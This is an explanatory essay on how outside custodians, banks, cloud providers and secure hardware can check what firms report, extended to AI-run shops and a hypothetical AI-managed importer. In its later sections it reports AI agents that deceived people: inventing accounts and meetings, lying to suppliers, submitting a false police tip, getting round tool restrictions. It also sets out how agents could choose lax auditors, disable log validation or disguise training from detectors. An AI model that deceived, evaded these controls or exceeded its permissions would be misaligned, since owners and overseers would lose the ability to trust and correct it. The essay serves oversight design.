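Prime then spent $76,367,247.90 on ether to meet withdrawals, according to the declaration. Brennan found that Prime bought the replacement ether with customers' cash, which left it short of dollars instead. Anyone who checked only the ether would have thought that Prime had fixed the problem. 404 Media reports that Prime did not tell customers or regulators for months. By August 2023 the wallet's contents were worth $38.9 million, but that amount is not directly comparable with what Prime spent, because ether's price had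 fallen sharply since the first purchases.

Besides the lost wallet, Prime lost $8 million, including $6 million of customers' money, when the cryptocurrency Terra collapsed, according to Blockworks' *Prime Core fell victim to mismanagement, felt ‘ripple effect’ from crypto winter*. Nevada's regulator had a state court put Prime into receivership, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 14 August 2023.

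The bankruptcy judge gave the wallet's history as background, taken largely from the company's own disclosure statement. The findings about Prime's records have firmer support, because Brennan testified about them and the customers' lawyers could question him. He said somebody had fraudulently manipulated Prime's internal ledger, so he relied on bank statements and the blockchain instead. Prime had not regularly reconciled the ledger with its bank accounts or wallets. It had mixed customers' cash with its own and appeared to have paid operating expenses from the same accounts.

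### Who owned what was left

In July 2025 the judge ruled that the cash and crypto Prime still held belonged to its bankruptcy estate. The customers who objected had not shown that Prime held their assets in trust. Their contracts let Prime invest customers' cash at its own risk and keep the profits. Even if a trust had existed, the customers would have had to trace their own assets, and Prime had mixed everything "hopelessly".

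Coinbits, one of Prime's business customers, argued that bitcoin is easy to trace because anyone can follow each transaction backwards on the blockchain. The judge found this theoretical, since the company's witness had not examined Prime's records and no customer had tried to trace any coins. The argument is also weak when customers' coins are mixed. If Prime combines 3 bitcoin from Nadia with 5 from Omar and later pays 4 to somebody else, the blockchain shows each transfer but cannot show whose 4 are left.

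Customers who withdrew their assets before the bankruptcy may still have to return them. In March 2026 a trust acting for Prime's creditors sued Zap Solutions, which runs the payment app Strike, over transfers made shortly before the bankruptcy. The trust seeks at least $13.9 million and 1,758.18 bitcoin, worth roughly $104 million at the price in late November 2026. SIFMA and the other trade groups want the judge to apply Article 8, because Zap's contract stated that Zap's property did not belong to Prime. The 2025 ruling did not consider Article 8 and excluded Zap.

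The trade groups have an interest in the outcome because their members include custodians. Their argument still seems reasonable, because a client who negotiated for ownership should be better off than one who agreed to let the custodian use his cash. But if a custodian owes its clients 100 coins and can deliver only 80, no ownership rule or contract can supply the missing 20.

### Custodians that depend on their clients or help them

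Prime's trouble with the wallet started with a mistake. Custodians can also fail because they would lose a client by telling the truth, as the allegations about Citco and Fairfield Sentry suggest. An investor can ask how much of a custodian's income comes from the fund it is supposed to check. If the share is a third, the investor should probably give less weight to the custodian's confirmation.

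A custodian or bank that colludes with its client is worse than no custodian, because investors trust its word. Law360's *Columbia Bank Must Face Suit Over $230M Ponzi Scheme* reports that a federal judge in Washington State let a bankruptcy trust pursue a claim that the bank helped the operators of a real estate business run a $230 million Ponzi scheme. The judge decided only that the trust's allegations were detailed enough for the claim to proceed. If they are true, anyone who wrote to the bank to confirm a balance would have been asking a participant in the scheme.

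### Do outside checks go with less fraud?

Cases like Madoff's and Prime's show how custody can fail, but not how often it works. Researchers have looked for patterns across many firms, mostly using broader measures than custody.

In *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, Dimmock and Gerken (2012) found that the disclosures investment advisers must file with the SEC helped predict fraud, including those about past legal violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring. An investor who avoided the 5 percent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have escaped 29 percent of the fraud cases and more than 40 percent of the dollar losses. The riskier firms did not compensate investors with better returns or lower fees.

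The 29 percent figure means that if 100 of 10,000 advisers commit fraud, the 500 rated riskiest include 29 of them, a fraud rate of 5.8 percent. The other 9,500 include 71, a rate of about 0.75 percent. The prediction is useful, but it misses most of the frauds, and 471 of the 500 advisers it flags are innocent. It also combines several kinds of disclosure, so the 29 percent does not measure how much custody contributes.

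In a later study, Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than firm-wide fraud, although the disclosures helped predict both. This is a little discouraging for investors, because outside custody is meant mainly to protect them from the firm. The disclosures may be less useful for predicting firm-wide fraud because the firm writes them.

Brown and colleagues studied 444 reports on hedge funds that a private investigation firm, rather than the funds themselves, prepared between 2003 and 2008. The funds were run by 403 advisers. The investigators compared managers' statements with information from auditors, administrators, custodians and brokers. In 21 percent of cases the manager had misrepresented past legal or regulatory problems, and in 28 percent the investigators found other statements that were wrong or that they could not verify. Overall,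 42 percent of the funds fell into at least one of these two groups.

Funds that misrepresented facts, priced their own holdings or did not use one of the four largest accounting firms were significantly more likely to have had legal or regulatory trouble. This is evidence for outside checking, though "trouble" included any lawsuit against the fund, and many lawsuits have nothing to do with fraud. A risk score built from the reports also predicted which funds would later fail, though funds fail for many reasons other than dishonesty.

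The investigators often struggled to get direct confirmation themselves. Most auditors would not discuss their audits, and some would not even say whether the fund was a client, even with the fund's permission. The investigators sometimes had to get the audit from the administrator or the fund, and they could not verify that it was genuine without the auditor's help.

The published version, *Trust and delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012), again linked weak internal processes to poor later performance and to funds disappearing, but found that these weaknesses did not influence investors' decisions. *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, an earlier study of hedge funds' SEC filings by Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, suggests from how much the funds had borrowed that lenders were better informed. Investors either lacked the information or thought it didn't matter.

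### Honest managers may choose outside custodians

Even a strong link between outside custody and honesty would not prove that custody prevents fraud. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 managers are honest and 100 are not. Of the honest managers, 80 percent choose an outside custodian, perhaps because it reassures clients. Only 20 percent of the dishonest ones do, and they go on to cheat their clients just as they would have done without one. The fraud rates are then

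outside custodian: 20 / (720 + 20) ≈ 2.7 percent,

self-custody: 80 / (180 + 80) ≈ 30.8 percent.

Fraud is 11 times as common under self-custody, even though outside custody has not prevented any of it. An investor should still avoid self-custody here, because choosing it is a sign that the manager may be dishonest. Making outside custody compulsory would not reduce fraud, however, because all 100 dishonest managers would get custodians and keep cheating. Investors would also no longer have self-custody as a warning sign.

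The real effect is surely not zero, since Madoff could hardly have reported the same trades if an independent bank had held the shares and written to his clients. But the example shows why a simple comparison can exaggerate the effect. Brown and colleagues cite Cassar and Gerakos, who found that hedge funds' internal controls were correlated with the fees their managers charged and argued that managers choose how much control to accept. Brown and colleagues adjusted for a related problem, clients' tendency to order investigations of funds that had recently done well, but this adjustment doesn't account for how funds chose their auditors or custodians.

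Changes in the law offer a better test because they affect managers who would not have volunteered, which reduces self-selection. Honigsberg (2019) compared misreporting by hedge funds before and after three changes in regulation. The SEC adopted a rule in 2004 that required most hedge funds to register, the courts struck it down in 2006 and let funds withdraw, and the regulation changed again in 2011. But registration brought disclosure, government inspections and compliance rules together, so an effect of registration would not show an effect of custody.

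The SEC's 2003 custody rule would be a closer test because it forced many advisers to use qualified custodians, but it also ended many surprise examinations by accountants. Even if fraud had stayed the same, custodians might have prevented some cases while the loss of those examinations allowed others.

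## Which facts about an AI-run organization outsiders could hold

AI agents have run several small shops since 2025. They set prices, ordered stock and in some cases hired people, but the companies behind the trials kept some control over the money.

### Who held the money in the first trials

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius kept its own notes of the shop's balances because the full history was too long for the model to process at once. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money and that Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Claudius's notes could not have exposed that error,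 but the payment company could have confirmed that the shop had no such account.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better stock records and machines in three cities. Few weeks still ended in a loss. Claudius could now send customers payment links, but Anthropic gave it no way to make payments, so it had to ask a human before it bought anything.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, to approve financial decisions. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and approved about eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, leaving a gap of $12,287.25. The actual gap was

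$15,000 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80,

so Cash was wrong by $63.55. Anyone can find this mistake by subtraction. If the revenue figure itself had been wrong, however, an owner would have needed the payment company's total to notice.

Andon Labs opened a larger shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026, with an agent called Luna as its manager. The company opened Luna's bank account, approves significant purchases and caps Luna's spending at about $100,000, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* By September, $60,000 of Luna's starting money remained, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

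AP (2026) reported that Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks. Sales seem to have slowed since. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. These results are weak evidence about what AI managers could do, since Andon Labs gave Luna a cheaper model than the best one available at the time.

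Outsiders also learn about these shops mainly from the company that runs them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000 and explains that the company monitors its agents for deception and scams against customers. Andon Labs therefore supplied the agents, supervised them and reported on them.

More businesses of this kind may follow. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, telephone, banking and a web browser so they can run other people's companies. It is still a research preview with a waiting list.

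An agent can also hold the private key to a crypto wallet. It then needs no bank to make payments, and no outsider can refuse one unless the owners have split the key.

### Sorting facts by holder

Most facts about a company's money and property have a possible outside record-keeper, whether people or AI agents run the company.

| Fact | Who could hold the record | Practice or proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
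| Cash and card payments | Banks and payment companies | Practice, including at Andon Market |
| Securities, land and company ownership | Depositories and public registers | Practice for companies in general |
| Wages and taxes | Payroll firms and tax authorities | Practice for companies in general |
| Orders, deliveries and debts | Suppliers, carriers, landlords and customers | The records exist, but owners have to ask for them |
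| Identity and permissions of AI agents | An issuer outside the company | Mostly proposal |

Suppliers and landlords could correct some of the false statements that agents make. Luna told NBC News by telephone that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, but the shop doesn't sell tea. Luna also wrote in an email that its job included signing the lease, but a human signed it. Luna withdrew the statement about tea within minutes. If it hadn't, NBC News could have checked the statement by calling the vendor.

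Counterparties can also show that a company owns less than it seems to. In the Andon Labs post about running the shop, Luna claims to have secured consignment deals. Under such a deal, the supplier normally owns each item until a customer buys it. If the shelves hold $12,000 of goods and $4,000 of them are on consignment, the shop owns $8,000 of goods. Someone counting the goods would need the suppliers' contracts to know which ones the shop owns.

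Existing records usually identify the company rather than the agent. Luna's two original shop workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, as Fortune reports, so a tax authority has Andon Labs on file as the employer. The bank's customer is also a company. If several agents share one account, the bank's record may not show which of them ordered a payment.

### Reasons, instructions, quality and goals

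In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A time clock run by an outside firm could confirm the late arrivals, but not that they were the reason for the dismissal. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

If the owners ask the agent for its reasons or read its notes, they only get another statement from the reporter. On 1 April 2025, Claudius claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. In its notes, it then described a meeting, which never happened, where Anthropic's security staff told it that somebody had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic's staff could deny the meeting because they had supposedly attended it, but nobody outside takes part in most of an agent's reasoning.

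Owners can deposit a copy of an agent's written instructions with a lawyer, who can then prove what the text was on a given date. The company could still run the agent on different instructions. To detect that, the owners need evidence from whoever runs the computers.

Outsiders can sample the quality of the work but rarely hold a full record of it. When the SFGate reporter tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. The payment company's record would show an ordinary sale, without the misunderstanding. Owners who care about service have to send their own shoppers or ask customers.

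An agent's goals are even harder for outsiders to keep on record. A charter records what the owners want the company to do, but an agent may pursue a slightly different goal that no one inside or outside the company has written down. The owners can only infer the agent's goals from what it does over time.

### A worked company

The arrangement proposed here is for a hypothetical company, Rowan Trading, which imports kettles and sells about $200,000 worth online each month. AI agents choose the products, order stock, set prices, keep the ledger and write the monthly report. The company's three human owners hire an accountant, Ingrid, to compare the agents' reports with outside records.

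| Fact | Holder | How the record reaches the owners | Who compares it | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Bank | Daily balance, sent to Ingrid | Ingrid, with the ledger | A gap over $2,000 that nobody explains within two business days |
| Sales | Card processor | Daily file, sent to Ingrid | Ingrid, with reported sales | Reported sales 2% above the file over a month |
| Stock | Independent warehouse | Weekly count, sent to Ingrid | Ingrid, with the stock ledger | More than 1% missing |
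| Debts | Suppliers | Replies to Ingrid's letters | Ingrid, with the list of debts | A debt missing from the ledger |
| Suppliers' owners | Company register | Ingrid's own search | Ingrid, before the first payment | A false name or address |
| Wages and tax | Payroll firm and tax authority | Monthly statements, sent to the owners | An owner who meets the staff | An employee nobody has met |
| Agents' permissions | Outside issuer | Notice of every change, sent to the owners | An owner, with the approved list | A permission the owners did not approve |
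| Purpose | The owners' lawyer, who keeps the charter | Ingrid's quarterly summary of payments | The owners | More than 10% of spending outside the charter |

The bank has to enforce the halt, because an agent might ignore an instruction to stop. When Ingrid or any owner orders it, the bank refuses all payments except wages, taxes and a short list of approved bills. Lifting the halt requires two owners acting together.

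This arrangement costs the owners money and causes delays. If Ingrid, the warehouse counts and the issuer cost $4,000 a month, that is 2 percent of sales, or a fifth of profit for a company with a 10 percent profit margin. A café with ten customers a day could not afford it and would have to settle for the bank's record and an occasional visit.

### A false sales report

Rowan's agents report sales of $240,000 for March. The card processor's file shows $190,000, so the reconciliation difference is

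D = $240,000 − $190,000 = $50,000.

The agents might cite the processor's 3 percent fee, which explains why only $184,300 reached the bank. It doesn't explain why the report is higher than the file, because the file lists sales before fees. The agents might also say that three shops bought $50,000 of kettles on credit. Ingrid finds the shops' addresses herself and asks them whether they owe the money. If they owe nothing, she orders a halt without first having to decide whether the agents lied or miscounted.

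The check fails if the sales are fake but the payments are real. Suppose the agents pay $50,000 to an accomplice for "marketing", and the accomplice uses the money to buy kettles that he never collects. The processor's file then matches the report. To catch the fraud, Ingrid has to question the marketing payment by asking for the contract and evidence of the work, or notice that the warehouse still has the kettles.

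### A payment to a colluding supplier

Next, an agent orders 1,000 kettles from a supplier at $30 each when other suppliers charge $22. The bank confirms a payment of $30,000, the warehouse counts 1,000 kettles, and the supplier confirms the price. Every record is accurate, but Rowan has overpaid by $8,000, so this is another case of authorized misuse.

If a human manager made the deal, Ingrid might find the manager's brother among the supplier's owners when she searches the register. An AI agent has no relatives to find, and the person who talked it into the deal may be a stranger to the company. Claudius, for example, gave away stock and discounts to people who kept asking. The register search is therefore less useful for an AI agent's deals, and Ingrid has to check the price.

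She should get competing quotes herself. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude models lied to suppliers, invented competitors' quotes and agreed prices with rival agents far more often than other companies' models did, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" in the same test, so the problem depends a good deal on the model. A simulation doesn't show how often an agent would do this with real money, but the results are reason enough not to rely on the agent's quotes.

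If a quote takes Ingrid an hour and she charges $150, checking every order over $10,000 is well worth it. The limit should apply to each supplier's monthly total. Otherwise the agent could split the $30,000 into four orders of $7,500, and none of them would reach her.

### A slow change of purpose

Rowan's charter limits it to kitchen goods. In January 2 percent of its spending goes on other things, and the share then rises by 1.5 percentage points a month as the agents pay programmers to build software for sale. A rule that compares each month with the one before, and triggers a halt at a jump of 5 points, would never work. A rule that compares spending with the charter passes the 10 percent limit in July:

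2 + 6 × 1.5 = 11 percent.

But the owners review the payments only quarterly. If spending is the same every month, the average for April to June is 8 percent, below the limit. The average for July to September is 12.5 percent, so they find out in October. With monthly reviews, they would have found out at the end of July.

The test also depends on who sorts the payments into types. If the agents label payments to the programmers "kettle research" and Ingrid copies the label, the share never rises, so she has to look up what each payee sells.

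Some changes of purpose barely affect the payments. For example, the agents could begin to exaggerate what the kettles do to sell more of them, and Rowan would still be buying and selling kitchen goods. The owners might learn of this from complaints or by reading a random sample of the agents' messages to customers, but this is the weakest part of the design.

### Why the agents must not choose the custodians

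These checks work only if the bank, Ingrid, the warehouse and the issuer answer to the owners. If Rowan's agents could appoint the accountant, they could pick one who asks few questions. If they paid her, they could delay her fee after an awkward letter, and if they could dismiss her, she would have a reason to keep quiet. If they could instruct the bank, they could have its reports sent to an address they control, as Peregrine's owner did with a post office box.

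Suppose one accountant in ten is careless, and the agents replace any who is not. The chance that they have found a careless one by the seventh appointment is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

Even without a plan to deceive anyone, an agent told to cut costs and avoid delays would tend to favor the accountant who raises the fewest queries, since every query takes time.

People can also mislead an agent about who is in charge. During Project Vend, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new AI chief executive. Claudius then announced that another employee, Mihir, had been elected as the actual chief executive. The project's overseers were able to take back control because Claudius had no power to appoint anyone. If a bank had relied on Claudius to say who could sign for the business, Mihir would have gained access to the account.

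Rowan's owners should therefore sign the contracts with the custodians themselves and pay them from an account that the agents cannot use. Replacing a custodian should require the approval of two owners, and the outgoing custodian should explain in writing to all three owners why it is leaving. The US custody rule requires a similar statement from accountants who resign. The agents can still suggest a cheaper bank, and may well be better than the owners at comparing fees.

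The owners can lose the power to choose custodians without formally giving it up. The SFGate reporter wrote that people "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. If Rowan's owners approve every change the agents recommend, the agents are choosing the custodians in practice. The owners themselves might also want to mislead a lender to Rowan, so he needs a custodian they cannot replace without his consent.

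### The false tip in Philadelphia

An outside record can exist for weeks without anyone using it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

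The police had not known about the false tip. They then searched the site's tip records and found it marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept the tip from wasting police time, but it also meant that no investigator would see it.

Anthropic could not alter the police record, so the record met the first condition for an outside check. But nobody compared it with what the model had done. The police had no reason to suspect that an AI company's test had produced one of their tips, and Anthropic could not see their files. The published accounts do not show how much of the 81 days Anthropic spent finding the problem and how much it spent deciding to report it.

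Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. In the other three, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tools. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names the public can't ask the organizations whether they agree that the impact was minimal, or whether there were other cases.

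Anthropic could have found the tip sooner by recording every form its models submitted and having someone outside the testing team review the list each day. The police could have found it sooner if it had carried a label identifying its source.

### Identifiers for agents

Such labels are mostly still proposals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues for shared systems outside the agents, including identifiers that tie an agent's actions to a person or company, certificates about how it behaves, and ways to report incidents and undo actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the login protocols that websites already use, so that a person can give an agent limited authority and others can verify that authority.

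At Rowan, an identifier of this kind could work as follows:

1. The owners ask an outside issuer for a credential for the purchasing agent. It names Rowan, limits each order to $10,000 with approved suppliers, and expires on a set date.
2. The issuer signs the credential digitally.
3. The ordering software attaches it to each order, so the agent cannot leave it out.
4. The supplier checks the signature and asks the issuer whether the credential is still valid.
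5. The supplier refuses any order over the limit, and the issuer keeps a record of the request.

Unlike a bank's balance report, the credential can block an improper order as well as expose it. But it proves only who gave the permission. If Rowan replaced the model behind the agent, or a thief copied the credential, the supplier would see no difference.

Cost is a serious objection, because suppliers and websites have to install the software before they can use the credential. A large retailer might do so to avoid fraud, but a police tip site or a family firm has much less reason to.

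Checking every credential with the issuer also takes time. If one check takes 0.2 seconds and an agent makes 20,000 requests a day, the checks add

20,000 × 0.2 = 4,000 seconds,

or a little over an hour. The issuer could instead give out credentials that last one hour, and suppliers would check only the signature and the expiry time. This is faster, but after the owners revoke an agent's permission, it could keep placing orders for up to an hour.

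The privacy objection is harder to answer. An issuer that receives every check learns whom Rowan buys from, and one identifier used everywhere would let websites track what a person's agent does for him. A tip site may also need to accept anonymous messages, because murder witnesses can have good reason to fear being identified. Requiring everyone to verify their identity would have kept the false tip off the Philadelphia site, but perhaps also some true ones.

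Under a narrower rule, only AI developers would have to label their agents' requests, and people could still write anonymously. Anyone who wanted to hide an agent could remove the label, but the rule would still have helped in July, because Anthropic was not trying to hide its model from the police.

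## Cloud and compute providers as record-keepers

Companies that use AI agents often run them on computers rented over the internet from a cloud provider. Writers on AI regulation use the broader term "compute provider" for any firm that supplies the specialized chips for training and running AI models. Either kind of provider can record what a customer's machines did, and the customer's agents can't rewrite that record.

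### What a provider can see

Suppose Rowan Trading, the kettle importer, rents ten machines for its agents and pays an AI company for each call they make to its model. The two suppliers can record a lot without reading Rowan's files or messages.

| Record | What it can show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, payment card, places of login | Give false details or use a shell company |
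| Chips and hours | Which machines the customer rented, and for how long | Very hard, since the provider does the measuring |
| Network traffic | How much data moved, when and where | Change the pattern of work, usually at a cost in speed |
| Storage | How much data the customer keeps | Keep data elsewhere |
| Power | How much electricity the machines draw | Change the pattern of work, usually at a cost in speed |
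| Calls to a hosted model | Account, time, model and length of text | Use another account or another model |

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), who interviewed six providers for *Governing Through the Cloud*, report that providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

Chips and hours set an upper limit on the work a customer could have done. If a company rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the limit is

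1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the company reports that it trained a model on those chips with 10²⁵ operations, the report is false, but if it reports 10²³, the bill can't show whether that's true, because the chips may have been idle or used for something else.

### Bills and activity logs

A provider writes its own bills and has a reason to get them right, since it loses money if it undercharges and can lose the customer if it overcharges. If Rowan's agents report that they shut down a machine on 1 March, but the bill includes that machine for all of March, Ingrid, the owners' accountant, has found a discrepancy.

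An activity log is more detailed. It lists who started a machine, changed a permission or deleted a file, but the customer often decides what the log covers and where it goes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a log called CloudTrail and delivers it to storage that the customer controls. AWS can also add evidence that would expose later changes to the log. *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* explains that this feature is on by default when a customer sets up a log through the website, but one command turns it off. An agent with administrator's rights over Rowan's account could run that command.

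Ingrid should therefore get the bill directly from the provider and require the agents to explain any gap in the activity log.

### Making a log hard to alter

A hash chain links the entries in a log so that changing one entry changes every code after it. Let xᵢ be entry i, and let H be a hash function, like the one in a Merkle tree. Each code depends on the new entry and on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ).

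As a toy example, let H multiply the previous code by 31, add 17 times the entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Rowan's agents use 40, 90 and 25 machine-hours on three days, and somebody later changes the 90 to 30.

| Day | Original entry | Original code | Altered entry | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 680 | 40 | 680 |
| 2 | 90 | 610 | 30 | 590 |
| 3 | 25 | 335 | 25 | 715 |

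If the forger changes only the entry, Ingrid recomputes day 2, gets 590, and sees that the log has 610. If he also changes that code to 590, day 3 no longer fits, because 590 and 25 give 715 and the log has 335. He can recompute the whole chain, and it will then be perfectly consistent. Ingrid can catch him only if she kept the original final code, 335, somewhere he couldn't reach. (With this toy function, unlike a real one, he could also look for a different false entry that gives the same code.)

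A provider can protect a log's hashes by signing them with a private key that the customer doesn't have. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, AWS produces a digest every hour, a short file containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest, so a forger would need its private key to replace one. Anyone checking the log first verifies the latest digest's signature and the hashes of its log files, and AWS software then works backwards through the earlier digests.

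He can delete a digest without the key. The digests go into the customer's own storage, and AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes extra protection against deletion as an option. Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or erased before a set date. Copying the log to an account that the customer can't administer gives stronger protection. Rowan's owners could send the copies to an account in Ingrid's name, for which the agents have no password.

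None of these methods ensures that an entry is true. If Rowan's own software writes "1,000 kettles inspected" into a log when nobody inspected any, the chain will preserve the false entry.

### What US brokers must do with their records

US brokers have worked under a rule of this kind for decades. SEC rule 17a-4 used to require brokers that kept electronic records to store them in a "write once, read many" (WORM) format, which prevents anyone from altering or erasing them. According to National Law Review, the broker also had to hire a third party that could download the records and promised to give them to regulators on request. Regulators could then get the records even if the broker refused to cooperate or had collapsed.

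In 2022 the SEC added an alternative to WORM. A broker may now use a system that allows changes, provided that it keeps an audit trail. If a clerk changes a recorded purchase from 500 shares to 300, the system can show 300 but must keep enough information to recreate the 500. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) notes that this requirement covers interim versions as well as the original. It doesn't cover drafts. For example, WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail for a broker's required daily record of trades need not include each update during the day.

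The SEC's chair argued in *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* that firms with audit trails in their everyday systems would no longer need a separate WORM (write once, read many) copy. Dropping that copy is reasonable as long as the people who can change a record can't also change its audit trail.

The other main change, which is harder to defend, lets a broker name one of its own executives, instead of a third party, to give regulators the records. An executive may be quicker to reach and know the systems better, but he works for the firm, and a dishonest firm can choose one for his loyalty. The SEC also created a different promise for outside firms that store a broker's records, including cloud providers, according to Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*. Because a cloud provider may be unable to read records that the broker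 has encrypted, it promises to help regulators get them and not to obstruct access.

Brokers can now choose either form of storage and either kind of person. For an AI-run organization, the older version looks safer, because an executive who has to ask the AI agents for his password can't give a regulator independent access.

### The proposal to use providers as intermediaries

Rule 17a-4 makes a firm preserve its own records, whereas Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers use their records to check what AI developers tell regulators. The idea grew out of Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which borrowed from banks' identity checks. The 2024 paper gives providers four roles: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying customers' statements, and cutting off customers who break the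 rules.

It also sketches how verification could work:

1. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day.
2. It checks the identity of any customer who wants that hardware.
3. The customer declares what it will run.
4. The provider's software compares the declaration with measurements from the machines, and staff look into doubtful cases.

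A provider in this role would both hold the outside record and do the comparison. It could also block a training run.

US law moved towards the proposal and then away from it. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

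Export controls have since revived part of the idea. On November 19, 2026, a BIS rule took effect that covers advanced chips for data centers with large customers from China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a license if they know a center will give such customers more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer over several buildings. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

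These data centers must now know who their large customers are and how much computing power those customers use, which are the basic facts Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals, and it doesn't require anyone to compare a US developer's reports with its provider's records.

### Telling training from other work

A provider's measurements are much more useful if they show what kind of work the chips are doing. Three studies from 2026 tested whether someone who can't see the code can distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference).

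In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect AI training from once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, and their software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they disguised the training in ways the software hadn't seen, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 percent. In those cases, the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the software, which a regulator would try to keep secret.

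Even the undisguised result would cause many false alarms in practice. The software caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If 10 of 1,000 readings come from hidden training, it flags

0.989 × 10 + 0.0306 × 990 ≈ 9.9 + 30.3 ≈ 40 readings,

and three out of four are false alarms. A provider would have to investigate before it reported anyone.

The bigger weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the chip. An operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from permitted work, much as Peregrine's owner forged bank statements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, the only chip they tested. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent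 accuracy. They also tried disguising training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested a detector on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the fourth raised that figure to at least 98 percent.

A regulator could put a meter on a large data center's power supply, though it could hardly put a probe on every chip. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to track this cycle as its timing drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.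 The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result.

These numbers are encouraging, but the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm. Nobody has yet published a test on a working data center whose operator was trying to hide something.

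The owners of an AI-run company could use such tests to check whether its agents had begun training a new model without permission. The tests couldn't distinguish an agent ordering goods from one deceiving a supplier, because both are inference.

### What secure hardware adds

A lawyer's copy of the approved instructions can't show which version Rowan's agents are running, but hardware attestation can provide some of that evidence. Some chips have a protected area with a private key that the company using the chip can't read. With such a chip, a check could work like this:

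1. The owners approve the agent's software, including its model and instructions, and give Ingrid a hash of it.
2. When the machine loads the software, the protected area computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. Ingrid sends the machine a new random number.
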